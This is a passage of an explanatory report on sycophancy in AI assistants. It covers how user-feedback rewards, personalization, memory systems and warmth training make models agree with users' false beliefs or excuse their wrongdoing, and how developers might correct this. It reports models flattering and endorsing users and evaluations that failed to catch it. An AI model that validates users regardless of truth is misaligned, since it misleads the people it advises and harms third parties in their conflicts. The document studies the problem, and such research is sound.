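total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

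Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the primary reward is 0.3 points higher for the warm-candid reply, and the thumbs reward is 0.5 points higher for the endorsing reply. If β is 10 and the two replies start with even odds, the assistant gives the warm-candid reply 95% of the time when w, the weight on the thumbs reward, is 0. That falls to 80% when w is 0.2 and 45% when w is 0.4. The primary reward is the same in all three cases, and each increase in w might look harmless in a test that didn't measure sycophancy.

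Thumbs data may also lean further towards endorsement than ordinary comparisons do. The person clicking wrote the message, and Shapira and colleagues expect the preference for agreement to be strongest in that situation. The user also rates a single reply without seeing a more candid one beside it, and Kwang and Swann's results suggest that ratings favor praise more than choices do. Both points are inferences, since OpenAI hasn't published the data.

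OpenAI did have some warning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But the company had asked testers to focus on tone and style and hadn't explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and its automated evaluations didn't catch the problem. It also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Users liked the new version, which persuaded the company to release it.

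OpenAI described its account as an early assessment, so we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes. The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they measured much the same thing as the thumbs data, which was whether people liked the replies at the time. A model that has learned to please users in the moment will tend to pass such a test and seem ready for release.

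## Personalizing: a different reward for each user

Personalizing removes the need for a compromise. With a single reward model, all 100 raters in the example get the warm-candid reply, which only 45 ranked first. If the developer learns and follows each person's ranking, all 100 get their first choice. But the whole gain comes from the other 55, who now get the endorsing reply, which tells them they were right to block their sister.

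### Learning a reward for each user

The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for every user, but this typically takes thousands of comparisons from each one, and hardly anyone will provide that many. Most methods therefore learn from everybody's choices and estimate only a short list of numbers, called a user vector, for each person.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced an influential version. It works roughly like this:

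1. The developer collects comparisons and records which ones came from the same person. The method doesn't need anyone's name, age or country.
2. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a person's comparisons and estimates that person's vector, z, along with how uncertain the estimate is.
3. A second network, the reward model, scores each reply using the prompt, the reply and z.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that they predict people's choices well. A penalty keeps each vector near a standard starting point unless the person's choices justify moving it.

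The Bradley–Terry model still applies, but now to one person at a time:

P(this user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a simpler formula. They assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base scores, so that only the weights differ between people. Suppose there are two base scores, one for acknowledging the feeling and one for endorsing the action:

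| Reply | Acknowledges | Endorses | Reward for the 55 (weights 1 and 2) | Reward for the 45 (weights 1 and −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsing | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Warm-candid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These weights reproduce both groups' rankings. The groups care equally about having their feelings acknowledged and differ only over endorsement. (Real systems learn the base scores from data, and the scores may not match anything that has a name.)

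The developer can quickly find out which group a new user belongs to. With these rewards, someone in the larger group picks the endorsing reply over the warm-candid one 73% of the time, while someone in the smaller group does so 12% of the time. One endorsing choice raises the probability that the user belongs to the larger group from 55% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. Shenfeld and colleagues' system chooses the questions whose answers would reduce its uncertainty most, and needs 10 to 20 answers per person. In their test with real users, its replies beat GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time.

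In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the reward model in Poddar and colleagues' method can learn to ignore the user vector, because it can predict many choices from the prompt and the reply alone. The model then gives the same scores for users with opposite tastes, so the developer is aggregating their preferences again without realizing it.

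Kim and Kim check for this by taking one person's comparisons, swapping every winner with its loser, and giving both versions to the encoder. The two sets describe people who disagree on every comparison, so their vectors should be very different. Swapping roughly reversed the sign of every number in the vector when the method worked, and left the vector unchanged when it failed. Kim and Kim now train the encoder to produce this reversal, which makes the failure less common.

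*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) shows that learning individual rewards also depends on whether raters' preferences differ in ways that would change which reply ranks first. Demographic variety alone isn't enough. If a thousand raters from fifty countries all liked endorsement equally, a reward model couldn't learn anything from their ratings about how much that taste varies.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalization methods on three datasets and found that their performance differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. But two of the datasets were synthetic, and one of those had disagreement built in. In the third, five people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the majority's choice matched each person's own choice 81–87% of the time. Personalizing could improve little there, especially since people aren't perfectly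 consistent in their own choices. None of the datasets was about validation, where disagreement may well be larger.

Personalized reward models can also get worse at things unrelated to taste. Dong and colleagues found that scores on safety and reasoning benchmarks fell by up to 20%, a decline they call a personalization tax.

### Profiles, memory and settings

Commercial assistants can personalize by putting text about the user into the prompt, without learning a separate reward for each user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep long-term memories. These are usually short written statements, such as that the user is vegetarian, which the app adds to the model's instructions at the start of a new conversation.

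The text can draw on more than chats. According to Jain, Park and colleagues in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Gemini can use a person's web search history, and the Meta AI app uses their Facebook and Instagram activity. Researchers have also combined the two approaches. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) gives a reward model a written persona of the user instead of a vector.

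Developers can also let people choose a style themselves. OpenAI published a help page on customizing ChatGPT's personality in 2025, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes an industry moving towards more personalization and user choice. The approaches differ in how much they need to know and in how easily a user can check them:

| Approach | What it needs to know | Can the user check it? |
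| --- | --- | --- |
| User vector | Roughly 10 to 20 choices by the same person | Hardly, since it is a list of numbers |
| Memory or profile | Facts and opinions from past conversations or other accounts | Yes, if the app displays the text |
| Personality setting | One explicit choice | Yes |

A setting is in one way the most respectful of the three, because people know they have made a choice. But they may not know what they have chosen, since a style called "supportive" could include endorsement as well as sympathy. A developer could avoid this by offering separate settings for how warm the assistant is and how readily it disagrees.

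### The case for personalizing

The argument for giving each user their own standard has five premises:

1. People want different replies to the same message, and this reflects their tastes, not just noise.
2. A developer can learn what someone wants from a small number of choices.
3. Adults are entitled to decide what kind of support they get, and they know their own culture and circumstances better than a developer does.
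4. A majority has no right to decide how an assistant talks to everybody else.
5. The person who chooses a style bears most of the cost if it turns out badly.

The strongest argument for personalizing is that a single reward model can badly harm a minority for a slight gain to the majority, as in the Pell Grant example. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that standard preference training favors the views of Western, highly educated people. Personalizing would also help people with OCD who are trying to avoid reassurance, regardless of what most users like.

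Answers should also fit the user's culture and situation, but much of this doesn't require the assistant to learn how much people like endorsement. In some families, blocking a sister also means being cut off from aunts, cousins and a shared business. If the user says so, that fact about their situation can properly change the assistant's verdict, unlike the user's wish to hear that they were right.

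There is good evidence that people differ, but it is much less clear that each person's taste stays the same. In the earlier calculation, 54.6% of people choose an affirming chatbot and, by assumption, 70% make the same choice on a second problem. A developer who gives everyone whatever they chose last time would then be right 70% of the time. This is better than the 54.6% from giving everybody the affirming chatbot, but far below the 100% in the example, which assumed fixed tastes that the developer knew perfectly.

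Tracking uncertainty about each user's preferences would help. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user as a range of possible preferences instead of a single point. A developer could use that range to stay close to the common standard until a user's choices clearly showed different preferences.

A more serious problem is that a person who chooses endorsing replies may not be asking for endorsement. Suppose the user with the sister picks the endorsing reply in all ten comparisons. They may have picked it because they believed it each time, and might not want an assistant to say the same thing if they had behaved badly. Most people who enjoy being told they are right also want it to be true, and an assistant that endorses them because their vector predicts they will enjoy it can't tell them whether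 it is.

Someone could still knowingly ask for an assistant that always takes their side. The appeal to autonomy is much stronger in this case than when a system infers the wish from clicks and never tells the person. The harms researchers have measured so far are also mostly small.

### What profiles and memory do to agreement

Several experiments suggest that information about a user often makes assistants more agreeable, even when nobody has asked for agreement. More agreement wouldn't necessarily be a fault if personalization were giving people what they wanted.

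Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and collected about 90 messages from each. They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, or with a memory profile that summarized it. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

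| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Memory profiles had a very large effect on some models. The share of Gemini's replies that excused the user rose from about 30% to about 75%. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user.

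Two other results support this suspicion. Some models became more agreeable even when given random conversations unrelated to the student. And for two models, students rated how accurately the model had inferred their personality, but higher accuracy didn't come with a larger rise in agreement. The change therefore looks more like general deference than support tailored to the students who wanted it.

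In political explanations, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini leaned towards a student's politics only when they had guessed those politics correctly. The shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is much closer to real personalization, although it's not clear that it's desirable in an explanation of tax policy.

The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a memory profile doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. Jain and colleagues caution that other ways of personalizing might still make GPT 5.1 more agreeable. It already has plenty of room to improve, since it finds no fault with the user in 41% of these conflicts.

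Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test that counted only inappropriate agreement. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, written as if from invented users and designed to draw agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

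Someone else's profile made little difference, so here the models seem to have responded to who the user was. The effect of the user's own profile shrank to 3.87 points when a long technical conversation separated it from the message. Reading an earlier personal conversation, even one with a different person, also slightly raised inappropriate agreement. The messages came from synthetic users and were designed to provoke sycophancy, so these effects show how sensitive the models are, not how often real users get bad advice.

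### How memories lose the correction

A stored memory can have a stronger effect than the conversation it came from. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user argued for a mistaken view, then tested whether models that had first answered a related question correctly would switch to the user's view. The moral questions had answers that most people agree on.

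When GPT-5.2 was given the full conversation, it switched on 5.7% of the moral questions. When it was given only what a memory system had saved, it switched on 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the system. The rate never exceeded 3.7% on science and medicine questions. This difference matters for personal advice, which is much more like the moral questions.

The main cause was what the memory systems left out. Suppose the user with the sister says that anyone who humiliates you deserves to be cut off, and the assistant replies that one joke hardly justifies this. A memory system may save "User believes in cutting off people who humiliate them" and drop the reply, so the assistant starts the next conversation with the user's principle but without the objection.

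With Mem0, the system behind the 41.2%, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the user's view or criticized it, but the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism. Accurate memories also corrected most of the moral answers that models had initially got wrong. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy substantially by saving the assistant's side of the conversation as well, or by summarizing the whole exchange. Either fix is fairly easy to make, and neither requires the assistant to forget anything about the user.

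*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures over-personalization more broadly, including bringing up irrelevant memories and repeating the same ones. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Only about a quarter of the benchmark concerns sycophancy, but models did poorly there too. On moral and social dilemmas, GPT-4o-mini's score for not automatically siding with the user fell from 83 out of 100 without memory to between 43 and 51 with it.

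Part of the reason is that memory systems retrieve something even when nothing is relevant, and models then give the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing the memories. The most effective methods helped by up to 20%, but often made the assistant worse at recalling things it should have remembered. Methods that preserved recall helped by at most 6.7%.

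Other benchmarks have similar results. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that a false but familiar memory makes models less accurate on factual questions. *PersistBench* reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on its sycophancy cases. The researchers used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail, so we can infer very little from that rate about ordinary use.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that memory tends to increase unwarranted agreement, but weak evidence about how much this harms anyone. In the month-long British trials, Kirk and colleagues found that giving a chatbot memory of earlier conversations mostly had no measurable effect on its users.

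### Can an assistant change its manner and keep its verdict?

The most promising response to these problems is to personalize how the assistant talks but not its verdict. Everyone who describes the same quarrel would get the same view of it, in the tone they prefer. The developer would learn each user's weight on the base score for acknowledgment and set a single weight on the one for endorsement for all users.

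Personalizing only the manner would change nothing in the example, because all 100 raters prefer the warm-candid reply to the blunt one and would get it, just as they would with aggregation. It helps only if some people dislike warmth. If 15 of the 45 preferred the blunt reply, a single warm-candid standard would give 30 people their first choice, while personalizing the manner would give all 45 theirs. The 55 who want endorsement still wouldn't get it. So this policy avoids most of the risk of personalizing but gives up most of the gain in satisfaction that made it attractive.

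It also assumes that manner and verdict can be separated. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the best evidence against this. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on facts, medical knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

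On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

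To check whether the training itself had damaged the models, regardless of warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on cold rewrites of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so warmth does seem to be responsible. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had a weaker and less consistent effect, but it still lowered performance by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated mistaken beliefs. Personality settings that work by adding an instruction may therefore carry a similar risk.

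The study shows that a model can learn deference from examples meant to teach only tone, but it doesn't show that every kind of warmth training must have this result. The examples came from general conversations, and the researchers didn't set out to include replies that comforted a sad person while telling them they were mistaken. A model trained on thousands of such replies might learn to do both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this kind of training, along with rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and say it is an open question whether it would work.

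Other evidence suggests that, with some care, a model's tone can be separated from its judgment. Isley and colleagues found that a model that writes its judgment first can then make the wording warmer with hardly any change to the verdict. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* instead gave affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and varied only how they treated people's views.

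A model can probably be made warmer without becoming less accurate, but this won't happen by itself. A developer who offers a warmer style without testing it may give less accurate answers to everyone who picks it. People who are sad or anxious might be especially likely to pick it, and accuracy fell most when users were sad.

Even a careful developer has to decide which changes in wording affect only the tone of a reply and which also change its advice. "I'd call her" and "you might feel ready to reach out at some point" differ in tone, but a user could easily read the second as permission to do nothing. The developer could test this by showing both replies to people who haven't seen the instructions and asking what each one advises. If they say the two replies give different advice, the setting has changed more than the tone.

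### Preferences the assistant helps to form

A personalized assistant may change a user's tastes while learning them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studies how people and language models shift each other's opinions. It warns that personalization could make models both more persuasive and more easily swayed, and so create an echo chamber around each user.

A simple model shows how this might work for validation. Let p be a user's chance of choosing the endorsing reply, and suppose that each week of use changes it as follows:

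new p = p + k × (share of endorsing replies received − 0.5)

If k is positive, endorsement makes people want more of it. Suppose k is 0.2, and a personalized assistant gives endorsing replies as often as the user would choose them. A user who initially chooses endorsement 55% of the time chooses it 81% of the time after ten weeks, while one who starts at 45% falls to 19%. Two people who were nearly alike now seem to have opposite tastes. The assistant predicts both accurately, and the developer may conclude that personalizing was right from the start. An assistant that endorsed half the time for everyone would have left both users' preferences unchanged.

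If k is negative, people tire of endorsement, and the same two users both end up very close to 50%. The evidence is mixed on which sign of k is more realistic. In the three-week American trial, people felt increasingly understood by their chatbots, and the feeling grew faster with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one, although neither kept any memory between conversations. In the British trials, by contrast, the friendlier chatbots lost much of their appeal, even as people grew more attached to them. Nobody has measured k for endorsement directly.

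A personalized system may also fail to detect when someone's taste changes back, because a user who gets only endorsing replies can't choose a candid one. Developers could reduce this problem by occasionally showing people two different replies and by giving recent choices more weight. They would still have to decide whether to follow a user's initial preferences or the ones they have after ten weeks of getting the replies they like.

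### Guessing who is vulnerable

To personalize well, a system has to learn things that people may not have chosen to reveal. Jain and colleagues asked two models to describe each student's personality from two weeks of mostly ordinary messages, and the students generally rated the descriptions as somewhat or very accurate. The paper also cites research in which models inferred personality from 15-turn conversations.

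It is unclear whether a model could detect excessive reassurance seeking or rejection sensitivity in the same way, but this may not be necessary, because a user vector that predicts who will choose endorsement could partly reflect these traits without anyone having labeled them. The developer could use that information to protect people, for instance by having the assistant offer less reassurance to someone who repeatedly asks the same question. An assistant trained to maximize satisfaction would instead give the most reassurance to the people who seek it most.

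Labeling people openly has its own problems. Suppose 5% of users seek reassurance excessively, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Only about 30% of the people it flags would have the trait. The rest would get a more guarded assistant for no good reason, and the company would hold a record much like a psychiatric diagnosis. Responding to behavior within a conversation, such as repeated questions about the same fear, would avoid some of this because it doesn't require a permanent label.

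### The sister's side

A personalized reward counts only the preferences of the person typing. When a user asks for advice about a conflict with their sister, her preferences don't count, though she may lose a sibling because of the advice and her children may lose an aunt or uncle. The idea that people bear the consequences of their own choices is therefore least plausible for advice about conflicts, where people may want endorsement most.

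The sister may also have an assistant. If both siblings come from the example's population and their tastes are unrelated, there is a 30% chance (0.55²) that both want endorsement. Each would then be told they were right and be less inclined to call. This would not happen if everyone got the warm-candid reply. A developer who personalized only the tone would also avoid it, because one sibling might get a gentle reply and the other a curt one, but both would get the same advice about calling.

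## Overriding: training against what users choose

If both siblings want endorsement but both assistants advise a call, the developer has overridden what two people chose. In a mild form of overriding, the assistant stops agreeing with false claims. In a drastic form, a company withdraws a model that people love. The argument for overriding has four premises:

1. Some users choose validation that leaves them worse off.
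2. They would not stand by the choice on reflection.
3. The developer can tell when this is happening.
4. Acting on it does less harm than leaving it alone.

A developer doesn't always need this argument. If a user's claim is false, accuracy is reason enough not to train the assistant to agree with it. The argument's premises matter most when the validation is true or nobody can check it. For example, an assistant might correctly tell someone with OCD that their stove is very unlikely to burn the house down. The answer could still strengthen the compulsion, which is why clinicians try to reduce reassurance.

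Some users almost certainly choose validation that leaves them worse off, but nobody knows how many. The three-week American trial found a small average fall in social satisfaction, which doesn't show how many people were seriously harmed. The share could be one in ten or one in ten thousand, and the right policy might depend on which it is.

### What people choose and what they want

Whether people would stand by a choice depends on whether we ask about their revealed or their informed preferences. A revealed preference is what someone's choices imply. If the user with the sister picks the endorsing reply every time, they have a revealed preference for endorsement. An informed preference is what they would choose if they thought clearly and knew the relevant facts, such as that the assistant endorses nearly everybody.

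People also have preferences about their own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called these second-order desires in 1971, and thought that having them was essential to being a person. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish they didn't. Someone who asks an assistant for reassurance every night may likewise wish they didn't want it.

Reward models learn from revealed preferences, often those of a rater who isn't the user. The best evidence of the other kinds of preference is what people say about themselves. A patient who asks their family to stop reassuring them has stated a second-order preference, and so has a ChatGPT user who writes instructions telling it to flatter them less. A developer who follows such a request overrides some of the person's later choices, but with that person's authorization. Overriding the choices of someone who has never made such a request is much harder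 to justify.

### Why behavior doesn't settle it

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why even a company that cares only about its users' welfare would find it difficult to infer what they want on reflection from how they use its assistant. The paper compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish the potato chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

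Kleinberg and colleagues model people looking through posts or videos, but their model also fits someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance. Each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self carries the person straight on to the next one with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

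The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. A visit then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, the person gains v − W per item. After that, the impulsive self keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and brings no benefit. So

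average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, the person stays away altogether. Here are four imaginary chatbots, with v at 3 and W at 1:

| Chatbot | q | p | Average length | Average benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More useful | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
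| As moreish as users will bear | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

A developer who sees only the length of conversations can't tell the more useful chatbot from the more moreish one. Both double the length, but the more useful one doubles the benefit, while the more moreish one halves it. If the developer keeps making the chatbot more moreish, conversations get longer until the benefit reaches zero, and then people suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

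But if moreish content is also more valuable to the reflective self, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that platforms can use even small amounts of additional data to find out whether this is happening. A chatbot company might, for example, ask a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad they had the conversation.

### The objection to "true" preferences

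The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to assumptions of this kind. They criticize behavioral economists who regard inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with complete information, perfect attention and unlimited self-control. They call this preference purification, and argue that it assumes a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how this agent thinks or why it should have consistent preferences.

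In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to part with it. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Better reasoning may not settle such questions. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit is, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. Joe may therefore have no hidden true preference to discover.

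The user with the sister might likewise choose the endorsing reply at midnight and the warm-candid one after breakfast. Either choice could reflect what they really want. They are calmer after breakfast, but at midnight they may remember more vividly how much the joke hurt, which is also relevant to whether they want their sister in their life.

Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have made a mistake, by a standard hardly anyone would dispute. They also think a two-selves model is perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. A user who has a plain fact wrong is like the electricity customer, and a user who keeps trying to stop seeking reassurance is like the drug user. Wanting somebody on one's side after a family row is a less clear case, more like choosing between cake and fruit.

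A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends purification without the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on a faultless reasoning process. This may well answer the philosophical objection, but a developer would still need to know a lot about the user's other attitudes and could learn very little about them from ten clicks on preferred replies.

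### Targeting depends on knowing who is harmed

Suppose that endorsing replies make 45% of users better off by 1 point and 10% worse off by 10 points, and that both groups choose them. The other 45% of users choose warm-candid replies, which count as 0 for everyone. The developer can give endorsement to all who choose it, withhold it from everyone, or use a detector to decide. Suppose the detector correctly flags 80% of the users whom endorsement harms and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

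| Policy | Contribution of the 45% | Contribution of the 10% | Average per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorse for all who choose it | +0.45 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| Withhold from everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold from those the detector flags | +0.36 | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| Withhold by coin flip | +0.225 | −0.50 | −0.275 |

Targeting beats a blanket rule here only because the detector is accurate. Targeting with a detector that caught 60% of the users whom endorsement harms and wrongly flagged 40% of the others would average −0.13, worse than withholding endorsement from everyone. Users' choices can't replace the detector, because users choose endorsement whether it helps or harms them.

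The best policy also depends on the size of the harm. If endorsement harmed vulnerable users by 1 point instead of 10, giving it to everyone who wanted it would average +0.35, slightly more than the +0.34 from using the detector. With this detector, targeting is best when the harm is between about 1.1 and 18 points. Above that range, the few people the detector misses lose so much that the developer should withhold endorsement from everyone.

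Nobody has shown that a detector this good exists for validation. If it used a single score that followed a bell curve in each group, the two groups' averages would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations apart. The traits tested so far haven't reliably predicted who is harmed, and nobody has tested reassurance seeking. Even a detector this good would make many mistakes. The users who want endorsement and get flagged would make up 17% of the population, and slightly more than half of them would have benefited from getting it.

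So the premise that developers can tell when validation is harmful is currently the weakest of the four. It is more plausible when developers need to judge only the reply, such as whether it agrees with a false claim.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief in the user's message. The developer needs to know which beliefs are false and which replies agree with them, but doesn't need to know anything about the user.

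Let p be the share of an assistant's replies that agree with the mistake before preference training. Training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(β × reward) before rescaling. Let M₁ be the average of this multiplier for agreeing replies and M₀ its average for correcting ones. After training, the share of agreeing replies is

new p = p × M₁ / (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

This is higher than p exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀, so this is the condition for training to amplify sycophancy. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply divides M₁ by e^(βλ). To stop agreement from rising, the penalty has to bring M₁ down to M₀. The smallest penalty that does this is

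λ = ln(M₁ / M₀) / β

If M₁ is already no greater than M₀, no penalty is needed.

For example, suppose an assistant has four equally likely replies to a user who is wrong about something. The two that agree have rewards of 0 and 1, and the two that correct the user both have rewards of 0.5. Agreement and correction have the same average reward, but training still favors agreement:

| β | Share agreeing after training, without a penalty | Penalty needed |
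| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 86% | 0.36 |

This happens because strong training concentrates on the single most appealing reply, here one that agrees. The penalty returns agreement to 50% but keeps the rest of what the reward model has learned, so the assistant still favors the better-written of the two agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this one changes the trained assistant least, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

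Finding a separate penalty for every message would take too much computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new messages. They therefore suggest a single penalty for all messages with false beliefs. This prevents agreement from rising on average, but the penalty will be too strong for some messages and too weak for others.

The correction is also modest, since it only stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. An assistant that agreed with mistakes 50% of the time before preference training will still do so afterwards. Earlier stages of training can produce plenty of sycophancy, so a developer would probably want a larger penalty.

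It also needs an agreement detector, such as another language model, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the assistant's internal activity. None of these is fully reliable. A reply like "You know your sister better than anyone" might pass as neutral, although many users would read it as support for blocking her. If the developer trains hard against a flawed detector, the assistant may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy, but they haven't tested whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training.

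The penalty as defined wouldn't apply to the user who blocked their sister, because nobody has established that this was wrong. A developer could extend it to all family quarrels, but that would also penalize agreeing with a user whose sister really had been stealing from their father.

### Rewards for what happens later

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Toronto and Purdue, proposes training on what happens to people after the conversation. It gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, but repeated for weeks, it may keep the user from facing that the other person isn't interested. Ratings of single replies would not penalize the answer for this effect.

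They describe three ways to reward better long-term outcomes, from cheapest to most expensive:

- The developer can score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty or keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. Somebody must still check that these features lead to better outcomes.
- The developer can train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. Replies that improve the prediction earn a reward.
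- The developer can follow people up and compare whole conversations, preferring those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance that the user will be glad of the conversation in a month. If the warm-candid reply raises this to 55%, its reward is 0.15, and if the endorsing reply lowers it to 35%, its reward is -0.05. Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the assistant can't earn more just by keeping the user talking. Anderson and colleagues point out that this kind of technique spreads a distant reward over individual replies but doesn't determine which outcome to reward.

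That choice is hard. Regret can miss mistakes, though it seems a sensible measure. Someone who cuts off their sister may never regret it, because they never find out how the call would have gone. They may also remember the quarrel as worse than it was, to feel at peace with the decision. Life satisfaction questionnaires avoid this problem, but a single reply from an assistant about a sister will hardly change the scores.

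The signal would also be very weak. In the three-week trial, 12 conversations lowered satisfaction with social interactions by 0.20 standard deviations. A study needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If each conversation contributed a twelfth of the effect, detecting the effect of one conversation would take about 57,000 people per group. The largest companies have enough users, but that many would have to answer a survey weeks later, and those who answered might not be typical.

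### Written rules and Anthropic's retraining

Developers can also override raters by writing down how the assistant should behave and training it to comply. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company used its constitution to reduce sycophancy in relationship advice.

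The researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, users asked for personal guidance. The researchers used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It detected sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were a more common topic than spirituality and accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic guidance conversations.

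Typically, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Users also pushed back more often in conversations about relationships than in those on other topics (21% versus an average of 15%). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

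Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each followed the constitution. This is a fairly clear case of overriding, because the users press for a different answer and the training teaches Claude not to give in.

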